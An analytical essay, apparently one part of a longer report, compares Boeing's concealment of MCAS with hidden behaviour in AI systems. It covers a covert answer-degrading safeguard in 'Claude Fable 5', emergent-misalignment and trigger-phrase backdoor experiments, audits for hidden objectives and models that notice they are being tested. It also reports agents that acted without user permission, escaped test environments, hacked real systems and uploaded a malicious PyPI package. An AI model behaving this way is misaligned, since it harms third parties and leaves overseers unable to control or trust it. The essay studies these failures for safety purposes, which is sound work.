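Before US airlines can fly a new airliner, one FAA group must approve it as airworthy and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG), must decide how much training pilots of the previous model need. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing, the AEG grades this training from Level A to Level E. Level B is generally a computer course, and Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator. The AEG publishes its decision in a report, which also contains information about certain systems that the manufacturer must include in US airlines' manuals and training, so keeping MCAS out of the report helped keep pilots from learning about it.

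Boeing had a financial reason to want the computer course. It developed the MAX to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient aircraft, and airlines could switch to the MAX more cheaply if their 737 pilots did not need simulator sessions. Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth jury finds former Boeing test pilot not guilty*. Boeing estimated that it saved $243.6 million.

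In March 2016, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, asked for MCAS to be removed from the flight manual. In about November 2016, Forkner and a colleague learned that MCAS could operate over a wider range than before and kept this from the AEG, according to the Justice Department's account in AINonline (2021). The AEG deleted all information about MCAS from its final report, published in July 2017.

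Other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider range, but the FAA group that decided what pilots would learn did not know about it.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG). According to the department, the conspiracy lasted from about November 2016 to December 2018, continuing after the Lion Air crash. Boeing admitted the facts, and the department agreed to defer the prosecution for three years.

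Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a fine. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion for the months when they could not fly the MAX, and the families of those killed were to receive $500 million. The sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of up to $487.2 million, but the Justice Department chose the lowest figure in the range, which was no more than Boeing had saved on simulator training. It also decided against an independent monitor, on the grounds that the misconduct was not widespread and senior management had not facilitated it.

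Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges. The U.S. Department of Justice accused him of deceiving the AEG (*Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*). His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the changes to MCAS and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit him. One juror told reporters that the affair looked more like a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to *Flying*.

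The case against the company lasted four more years. Most of the dates below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's public case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2021 | The department charges Boeing and defers the prosecution |
| 26 January 2023 | Boeing pleads not guilty at an arraignment |
| 14 May 2024 | The department finds that Boeing broke the agreement by failing to run a proper programme against fraud |
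| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| 5 December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea agreement |
| 29 May 2025 | The department and Boeing sign an agreement not to prosecute |
| 6 November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge at the department's request |
| 31 March 2026 | A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, rejects petitions from victims' families |
| 18 June 2026 | The Fifth Circuit issues its mandate, after refusing a rehearing in May |

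Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing had to pay another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million to a fund for the families and more than $455 million for its own compliance and safety programmes, according to The Spokesman-Review. It could also choose its own compliance consultant. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, O'Connor agreed with the families that this did not make Boeing accountable enough to keep the flying public safe. The department had argued that it might lose at trial, citing Forkner's acquittal. O'Connor called that argument "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed an admission of every element of the charge. He dismissed the case anyway, because the law let him refuse only if the prosecutors had acted in bad faith or given no real reasons.

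No jury heard the case against Boeing. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer complained that the Fifth Circuit had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. The court reasoned in 2026 that Boeing's 2024 breach had ended the agreement, so there was nothing left to challenge.

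Boeing's admission and Forkner's acquittal conflict over what he did, but the admission binds only the company, and a jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. Boeing as a company knew about the stronger MCAS, since its engineers had built it and its managers had approved it. Whether the people who dealt with the AEG knew enough, early enough, remains in dispute, but the pilots were uninformed either way.

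### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The closest AI parallel to Boeing's silence about MCAS lasted a few days. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but adds safeguards against misuse. One safeguard weakened the model's answers to requests about developing frontier AI (the most advanced models) without notice to the user.

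Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page document. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard covered work such as building the systems that train large models and designing the chips that run them. Anthropic named three methods it could use:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text the model reads.
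- **Steering vectors** are patterns of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of extra or altered weights, which changes the model's behaviour without retraining all of it.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Together, these figures suggest that the effect on those organizations was not negligible. If they sent as much traffic as the average organization and received nearly all the weakened answers, at least about 30% of their requests would have been affected (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The true share was probably lower, because companies that build AI are likely to be heavy users.

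Outsiders would have had trouble finding the safeguard. At a rate of 0.03%, a tester who sent 200 typical requests would have had about a 6% chance of triggering it at least once. A tester who did trigger it would have seen only a worse answer, which language models sometimes give anyway.

Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. The next day Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible, and on 11 June it revised the system card. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

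### Which safeguards were hidden

Some news reports gave the impression that Fable 5 had been secretly switching users to a weaker model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described it as quietly rerouting requests, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that it would default to a less capable model. Readers could conclude from this that the fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology were hidden too.

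Anthropic's documents show that they were not. Its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation instead of Fable 5, and promised: "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." The original system card contrasted these visible safeguards with the one on AI development, and stated that Fable 5 would not hand requests about AI development to another model.

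| Subject of the request | In the apps at launch | In the apps after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | The same |
| Frontier AI development | Fable 5 answers less well, without a notice | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice |

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes a different arrangement for developers who use the API. By default, the service blocks a flagged request and returns the reason, and the developer can choose to have another model answer the request.

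### The case for hiding it and the case against

Anthropic's reasons for restricting this work differed from its reasons for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that ban does little to stop the developers most willing to break it. A spokesperson later added that the safeguards protect a US lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them.

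In a statement that appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic gave practical reasons for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden one can be narrower, so it could release the model sooner and wrongly flag very few requests. It warned that users might see more false alarms once the safeguard was visible.

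Users could not check the claim about false alarms while the safeguard was hidden. They could have challenged a mistaken refusal, but a poor answer gave them no reason to suspect a safeguard. Ready, a developer who had trained a ranking model for his small travel app, said that if Claude gave him bad advice about the model, he could not tell whether Claude was confused, his problem had no solution or a hidden policy had applied. He also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around frontier AI work, because ordinary companies now train models too.

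Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, which would widen its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. *Interconnects*, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using the model to build rivals, but called the secrecy a serious mistake.

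Making the safeguard visible answered Ready's complaint about not knowing. It did not answer Howard's or Ball's, since the restriction remains.

Anthropic was considerably more open than Boeing. It disclosed the safeguard in its system card on the day of release, and outsiders who read about it forced a change within two days. 737 MAX pilots had no such document, and most learned of MCAS only after 189 people had died. But a system card is weak protection for users. Few customers read 319 pages, and even those who did could not have known which of their answers the safeguard had weakened. The safeguard still fits the definition of hidden authority, because users could not see when it was acting.

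### How training produces behaviour nobody chose

MCAS did what its written requirements specified, so a Boeing employee could look up its limits. A language model's behaviour has no such specification. Training strengthens whatever raises the model's score, including habits its developers did not intend, as the GPT-4o update showed. These habits are spread across billions of numbers, so nobody can simply read them.

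Training a model on one narrow task can sometimes change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

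To find the cause, the researchers trained another copy on similar insecure code, but in these examples the user had requested it for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The hostile model seems to have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code, such as that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It then gave hostile answers only when the phrase appeared, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

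The experiment shows that the effects of a training mistake can spread beyond the area where it was made. Companies do train models on code with undetected flaws and on scores that reward the wrong thing, though none would knowingly train a product the way the model in the experiment was trained. The 20% rate was measured on chosen questions and is not an estimate for any model on sale.

Safeguards can have unplanned effects as well. Early prototypes of Fable 5's hidden safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, according to Anthropic's revised system card. Anthropic noticed this during development, and the launched version did not have the same effect. A company can also see a behaviour without understanding it. Anthropic found outbursts of frustration, including swearing, in the transcripts of Mythos 5's training. These became rarer as training went on, but Anthropic remained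 uncertain of their cause.

### What tests and monitoring can find

A developer can look for behaviour it doesn't know about by having people or other models question the new model and search for problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an audit works. They trained a model to pursue a goal that it would not admit to, which was to include in its answers whatever features it believed scoring systems overrated, even when users would not want them. For example, the model would add chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong. Four teams who did not know the goal then tried to discover it.

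The three teams that succeeded could all examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth had only the access an ordinary customer has, and it failed. One trial with four teams cannot give a reliable success rate, and the teams knew that there was a goal to find, which a developer usually doesn't know. Still, the result suggests that customers cannot be expected to find such behaviour, and that the duty to look falls mainly on the developer or on auditors with similar access.

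Anthropic also runs automated audits. For Mythos 5, it wrote about 1,440 scenarios and had two other models investigate each one, for about 2,880 investigations in total. The rarer a behaviour is, the less likely these audits are to find it. If it appears in a fraction *q* of investigations, the chance that at least one of *n* investigations shows it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| How often the behaviour appears | Chance that 2,880 investigations show it | Expected cases in ten million sessions at the same rate |
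|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 10 |

If the audit finds no case of a behaviour, the developer can be 95% confident only that it appears in fewer than about one investigation in 960. This calculation is pessimistic because the auditing models try to provoke bad behaviour and each investigation usually contains many conversations, but optimistic because it assumes that the auditor recognizes the behaviour and that the model acts the same in tests as in real use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often showed signs of knowing that it was being tested or graded, and did not always mention this in its written reasoning.

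Monitoring real use can find what tests miss. Anthropic ran automated graders on 40,000 Claude Code conversations per model from pre-release trials to assess the mood the model expressed. About 1.4% of Mythos 5's sessions were negative, and the most common cause, in 34.7% of those, was that the model had acted without the user's permission. That is about one session in 200. The true rate of unauthorized actions is probably higher, because the graders were not checking for them and would have missed any that passed without complaint.

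### Whether ignorance is the lesser fault

Most people judge a company more harshly for hiding a danger than for missing one, and the law often does too. The charge against Boeing was about deception, and Forkner's defence was that he had not known. Concealment also betrays people by taking away their choice to protect themselves, which a developer who honestly did not know has not done.

But the moral ranking is a poor guide to danger. A company can stop concealing a behaviour as soon as it decides to, as Anthropic did in about a day, but a behaviour it doesn't know about continues until a test, a monitor or an injured person reveals it. Nobody at Anthropic was hiding the false murder tip, yet it went unnoticed for ten weeks.

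A company can also choose not to find out what its product does, and it would have a reason to do so if ignorance were always an excuse. US sentencing guidelines count wilful ignorance against a company. The calculation of Boeing's fine added points because someone with substantial authority had "participated in, condoned, or was willfully ignorant of the offense". Punishing a company for every unexpected behaviour it reports would be equally unwise, because the companies that look hardest would be punished most. Fault is better judged by how hard a company looked, given how much damage its product could do.

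Boeing concealed some things and did not know others. It knew that MCAS existed and had grown stronger, that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it, and that the AOA DISAGREE alert did not work on most aircraft. It did not know how ordinary crews would handle repeated MCAS inputs while several alarms were going off, because it had not tested that. Telling pilots about MCAS would have helped the Lion Air crews. But the Ethiopian crew's manual carried a warning by then, and they still crashed. Disclosure addressed the concealment but not Boeing's untested assumption about how pilots would respond.

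A limit on authority is the only one of these protections that works even when nobody has found the problem. The original cap of 0.6 degrees on MCAS would have restricted each false input, even if nobody had foreseen its cause. The Claude agent that browsed the web in July 2026 could not have sent the murder tip if it had been unable to submit forms, whatever its training had led it to do. Blocking form submission would also stop an agent from booking a flight for its user, so a developer has to set limits separately for each kind of task, and should make them tightest where it has tested the least.

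## Whether hidden automation adds complexity, tight coupling or neither

Pilots facing a false MCAS activation could not easily see what was moving the tail, and they had little time to correct it. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial disasters, called the first kind of difficulty interactive complexity and the second tight coupling. He argued that a system with a lot of both will eventually have an accident that no amount of care can prevent. His terms help distinguish the harm caused by hiding MCAS from the harm caused by its power over the tail.

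### Perrow's two terms

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) describes how a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room indicator showed only the order sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core, and they cut back the emergency cooling because they feared overfilling another part of the system. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures in the accident. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

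Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways operators do not expect or cannot see. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a page of passages copied from Perrow's book, describes the Dauntless Colocotronis, an oil tanker that scraped a sunken wreck near New Orleans. The gash was where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew could not have known that a slight jar had connected the cargo to the engines. Nobody had intended that connection, but Perrow's definition also covers connections that designers intended but that occur too rarely for operators to recognize.

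A tightly coupled process leaves little time, slack or alternative once something goes wrong. Its steps cannot wait, they must happen in a fixed order, and the only backups are those designed in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause or improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled.

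Perrow also distinguished two types of accident. In a component failure accident, something breaks and the damage follows a foreseeable path, as when a dam gives way. In a system accident, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way nobody anticipated. Perrow called system accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they are much rarer than component failure accidents.

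### MCAS under each term

Perrow's encyclopedia entry lists typical features of complex and tightly coupled systems. The table applies some of them to a 737 MAX with a faulty angle-of-attack vane.

| Perrow's feature | 737 MAX with a faulty vane | If every pilot had known about MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity: one part feeds several others | One vane affected the stick shaker, the speed and altitude readings and MCAS | No change |
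| Complexity: feedback loops | Releasing the trim switch let MCAS start again | Same loop, but pilots might have cut the power sooner |
| Complexity: indirect information | The trim wheels turned, but nothing identified MCAS as the cause | Same signs, but easier to interpret |
| Complexity: limited understanding | Lion Air's crews did not know that MCAS existed | Mostly removed |
| Coupling: the process cannot wait | MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction | No change |
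| Coupling: few substitutes | The cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim | No change |

MCAS clearly fits the definition of complexity from the pilots' side. One vane caused all three symptoms, but the stick shaker and conflicting speeds suggested a problem with the instruments, while the dropping nose suggested a problem with the trim. Perrow's remark that "sometimes, we must believe before we can see" describes the crew that flew to Jakarta on the evening before the first crash, who corrected the trim several times before they noticed that the aircraft was moving it.

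For the engineers, MCAS was much simpler. A signal went from the vane to a computer and then to the trim motor, and in 2015 one Boeing engineer asked about a failure of that vane. Unlike the tanker's leak, which surprised everybody, the path from the vane to the tail surprised only the pilots. Hiding a simple mechanism can therefore make it complex for the people who operate it.

The coupling was fairly loose at first and became tighter as the flights went on. The Jakarta crew cut power to the electric trim and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. On flight 610 the crew extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from running for almost two minutes. Perrow expected this kind of lucky substitute mainly in loosely coupled systems. The pilots did not know that the flaps were stopping MCAS, however, and retracted them. On flight 302 the plane's speed made the hand wheel too hard to turn, which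 removed the backup Boeing had designed. The crew could still try to slow down or restore the electric trim, but restoring it also restored MCAS.

### Whether concealment changes the system

One could argue that hiding MCAS changed nothing about the aircraft. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) describes Boeing's bulletin of 6 November 2018, which warned that false angle-of-attack data could push the nose down repeatedly until the crew deactivated the system. The bulletin changed no wiring or software, so on this view it affected only what pilots knew.

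Perrow defines a system more broadly, to include procedures and operators as well as design and equipment, so a pilot's manual and training are also part of it. Boeing changed both when it had MCAS removed from the manual, because nobody could write a checklist or training exercise for software the manual did not mention. This broader definition is better for judging safety, because a safety case that relies on the pilot's response also depends on what the pilot knows.

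Hiding an automated function adds complexity, and giving it power that people cannot easily resist or reverse tightens the coupling. The three flights fit this division, though they are too few to prove it. The Jakarta crew knew nothing about MCAS but landed safely because they still had time and a working hand wheel. The Ethiopian crew had a written warning and cut the power within 38 seconds, but they ran out of ways to recover. Concealment made crews spend more of their time working out what was wrong, though it did not shorten the time before an aircraft became uncontrollable.

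An automated function can be hidden without being tightly coupled. Claude Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that weakened some answers about AI development, and users could not tell why those answers were poor. But a poor answer had no further effect until a user acted on it, and critics had time to object and get the policy changed. Critics still disliked the restriction after Anthropic added a notice, but it then added little complexity and no tight coupling.

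### The objection that the crashes were preventable

Many people who have studied the 737 MAX would not call its crashes "normal". An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that Boeing's managers and engineers "were not stumped by the complexity or unpredictability of a new technology", but put profits before safety, did not think through the consequences, or did not speak out loudly enough.

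Perrow's criteria support this objection. He writes in his encyclopedia entry that in a typical system accident there is no pressure to produce and nobody has done anything seriously wrong. He therefore excluded the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. By this test the 737 MAX crashes were not normal accidents, because Boeing was racing a competitor, wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had used two sensors in an earlier version of MCAS.

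Perrow's judgement of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster shows how much the label "normal accident" depends on people's conduct. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Perrow (2011) gave Fukushima as an example of the disasters that result from normal accidents. A year later the plant's owner, TEPCO, admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, then called the disaster a management failure, "aided by complexity and coupling but not caused by it". The reactors were the same in both accounts, but the evidence about the managers had changed. Perrow was also writing more about such failures by then, and the subtitle of his later book chapter, *The Enduring Sources of Failure*, names organizations, executives and regulators.

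His phrase about Fukushima also fits the 737 MAX. Poor decisions at Boeing caused the danger, and complexity and coupling turned it into two crashes. If Boeing had kept the original 0.6-degree limit but otherwise made the same decisions, a false reading would probably have been a nuisance that crews reported after landing.

Perrow predicted in 1981 that companies would resist calling an accident normal, because that would mean admitting it could happen again. They would rather blame one faulty part or one careless operator, because they could fix that. After the Lion Air crash, which happened less than five months before the second crash, Boeing first focused on the airline's maintenance and suggested that the pilots were at fault, according to MIT Sloan.

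A company could also misuse the theory in the opposite way, by calling its own accident inevitable. Perrow meant the label as a reason to act. If a system could kill hundreds of people at once, he wanted its owners to abandon it, scale it back sharply or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

### Rival accounts

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, argues that Perrow should have rated designs rather than whole industries. He put aircraft in his most dangerous category, yet airliners have a very low accident rate. He also admitted that he might have judged some systems to be tightly coupled because they had many accidents, which would make his argument circular. Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe because designers divided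 the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct mistakes.

MCAS supports them on this point. The 737 MAX and the KC-46 tanker came from the same industry and company, but the coupling was much tighter on the 737 MAX than on the tanker, which had a more cautious version of MCAS.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow that extra safety equipment can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed for safety in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they fault Perrow for treating added backups as the only remedy, when engineers can also simplify a design, remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. The repair of MCAS used both kinds of remedy, adding a comparison between two vanes and limiting how far MCAS could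 move the tail.

They also note that an accident can happen when no part has failed. Leveson's STAMP model treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, whether a person or a computer, relies on a picture of the thing it controls, and accidents happen when that picture is wrong or when nothing enforces the limits. The MCAS software met its requirements, but its input wrongly indicated that the aircraft was near a stall. The Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS, and the FAA official who agreed to drop it from the manual thought it was still the earlier, weaker version. This account is more useful than Perrow's for preventing accidents because it identifies which picture to correct and which limit to enforce.

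The sociologist John Downer proposed another category, the epistemic accident, in which engineers rely on a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, an older 737 that lost part of its cabin roof in 1988. Small cracks had joined up in a way that engineers, relying on accepted tests and theories, had not expected. In Downer's view, more diligence could not have prevented such an accident, but engineers could learn from it.

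The 737 MAX fits this category poorly because Boeing had evidence against its belief about pilots' reactions, including the test pilot who took more than ten seconds to react. Some AI models' behaviour fits it better. For example, few people would have predicted that training a model to write insecure code would make it hostile on unrelated subjects. Developers can expect more such surprises, and good management alone will not prevent them.

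In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) borrow a different idea, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's rocket seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Barkett and colleagues describe four causes of this growing acceptance of problems: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organizational structure that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, and weakening independent oversight.

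The 737 MAX shows the last two causes clearly but is a weak example of the whole pattern. The aircraft had been in service for only 17 months when the first one crashed, so Boeing had not grown used to repeated MCAS misfires. Barkett and colleagues also write that the pilots on both flights could not override MCAS, although the Ethiopian crew did cut its power. The closest match to Challenger is the period after the Lion Air crash, when the MAX flew for more than four months with a known fault.

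Barkett and colleagues argue that all four causes are present in AI companies. The companies race one another, treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and write and enforce their own safety policies, and warnings from their safety researchers may not affect release decisions. But the paper concedes that the same facts also fit companies that are learning from experience, and that these companies discuss their risks far more openly than Boeing did. It proposes testing which explanation is right by comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety findings if a company is learning, and should loosen its rules after competitive events if it is drifting. Until someone runs this test, the claim that AI companies are drifting remains plausible but unproven.

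False assurance can also affect individual users. In Anthropic's experiment, testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. Nothing had gone wrong, which may be why they had stopped reading closely.

### Chat answers and live permissions

A chat answer is loosely coupled because a person reads it before anything happens. The reader can wait a day, ask someone else or ignore it. Millions of people who share a model may receive the same bad advice at once, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery, but one conversation does not directly affect the next. Perrow noticed the same pattern in the year 2000, when many computers failed over the date change but the failures stayed separate because the systems were less connected than people had feared.

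An agent with live permissions can act on the model's output before anyone reads it. Coupling depends far more on those permissions than on the model. The same model can be loosely coupled in a chat window and tightly coupled in a harness that lets it delete files, just as MCAS was milder with a limit of 0.6 degrees.

Agents are also complex. An agent has eight layers that can affect what it does, from the trained model to background runs, which makes 28 possible pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2). A ninth layer would raise that to 36. Most pairs never cause trouble, and Perrow stressed that even complex systems consist mainly of simple, planned interactions. But a user who does not know that a layer exists cannot anticipate how it will interact with the others.

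The data loss at the Mythic Society, the heritage organization in Bengaluru, shows how such layers can combine. According to the user, a faulty cache-clearing command deleted far more than it should have, the agent's own safety classifier blocked its attempts to stop the deletion, and the drive then permanently erased the data.

Only the command was faulty in the ordinary sense. The classifier was there to protect running work and the drive was doing routine housekeeping, but together they turned a small mistake into a permanent loss. This is closer to Perrow's system accident than either 737 MAX crash was, though a company that sells such an agent should still have tested whether its classifier could block an attempt to stop work in progress.

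Agents also differ from the systems Perrow studied in how failures combine. On the tanker, failures coincided by chance, whereas an agent trying to finish a task may try one route after another until it finds a combination of weaknesses that works. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, when agents under evaluation escaped their test environment by using several security flaws in sequence, then broke into another organization's live systems. The rarity of a dangerous combination of flaws may therefore offer less protection against an agent than against chance.

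### Loosening the coupling

Nobody can foresee every way that an agent's layers might combine, but a developer can arrange for a bad combination to do less damage.

Delay is one way to do this. When an agent deletes a file, the harness could move it to a holding folder and erase it a day later, so the drive would keep the data until then. The Mythic Society's deletion lasted four minutes, and a day would have been enough time to notice the mistake and reverse it.

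Staging divides a job into steps and checks the result of each step before going further. An agent could clear one folder, then confirm that nothing outside the cache has changed before clearing the next. The checks have to happen within each job, because a record of successful jobs does not show that the next one is safe. The agent that destroyed 48,000 files had completed ten similar jobs without trouble. Barkett and colleagues recommend the same approach for releasing new models. They would require fresh evidence of safety at each stage and keep the power to halt a release separate from the power to ship it.

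Undoing a deletion requires a copy the agent cannot reach. A backup on the same drive, or one that the agent's password can delete, is likely to disappear along with the original. Perrow called this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables both a part and its backup.

Each of these measures adds another part, and the classifier at the Mythic Society shows that a safety device can make an accident worse. Removing permissions avoids this problem. If the agent had been able to write only to the cache folder, the mistake would have destroyed only files that the software could rebuild. A developer can also let commands that only stop the agent's own work skip the classifier, unless stopping halfway would do harm.

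Leveson and colleagues point out that tightly coupled designs are often more efficient than loosely coupled ones. An agent clearing old files can wait a day with almost no harm, but an agent booking the last seat on a flight cannot wait that long. Purchases need some other form of slack, such as a spending limit or a fare that the user can cancel.

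## Fixed physics and one function against a general-purpose model

MCAS and AI models differ technically in several ways. Some of these differences make the lessons of the 737 MAX harder to apply to AI, while others mean that an AI agent can have the same fault in a worse form. One difference is that a developer can delay an agent's actions to give people more time, whereas nobody could slow the fall of flight 610.

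### Fixed output and varying output

MCAS was a short rule that depended on a few inputs, such as the angle-of-attack reading, the Mach number and the flap position. The same readings always produced the same command, so engineers could map the conditions that would trigger it. One realistic simulator session, with an angle-of-attack vane stuck high and every alarm sounding, would have shown Boeing the problem.

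A language model can respond differently to the same input, and in a long task a small early difference can lead to very different actions later. Anthropic saw this when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. In one, an internal research model stopped its attack after working out that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model many times from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

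One test without unsanctioned actions is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave. In hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, a tester would have a 31% chance of seeing none in five runs (0.79⁵), and would need 13 runs to bring that chance below 5%. These figures cover only one kind of task.

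This difference weakens the comparison, because one good test would have exposed the flaw in MCAS but cannot show that an agent is safe. Agents are no safer for it, since both the software and the people supervising it vary, whereas on the 737 MAX the crews varied but the software was predictable.

### One function and many possible powers

MCAS could move one part of the aircraft by an amount its engineers had set. An agent's powers depend on the tools and accounts that people connect to it, so a general claim that "AI" has hidden authority means little. MCAS has to be compared with a particular agent and its permissions. If those permissions are few and fixed, a developer can list the worst thing each one allows, much as Boeing could have done for MCAS.

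Such a list can include only the connections the developer knows about. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account. It tried to get cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for the registration, failed, and turned to a free email service. It then uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

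Before AI agents were common, safety engineers called something similar "accidental autonomy". *The Emergence of Accidental Autonomy* (Faulkner and Nicholson, 2020) uses MCAS as its example of a system that gains independent control through a series of small changes. The term fits the PyPI incident better than MCAS, because Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, while nobody had decided to give Mythos 5 internet access.

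### Software that people can pause

A crew in a dive has to recover the aircraft while it is still flying. People can usually stop software while they work out what went wrong, and they can often restore what it changed. This is the strongest technical reason to expect less harm from an agent than from MCAS, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem.

The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the company discovered them only afterwards. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that also had internet access. The fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

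AISI's agents were active on the live internet from 25 to 28 July 2026, according to the technical report that Willison quotes. They took unsanctioned actions in 19 of 122 attempts at two challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* states that AISI's security team caught the agents after noticing unusual data transfers. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the year's incidents was that the agents "weren't being monitored".

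An agent may also lack a way to stop itself. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not abort its task and went on to break into third parties' systems.

A live service can take hours to recover even when engineers are watching it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a six-hour failure of Amazon's retail site in March 2026 that blocked checkout for millions of customers. Internal documents linked a trend of such incidents to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident had directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code had not caused it, so the case is weak evidence about AI.

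### One fault in many copies

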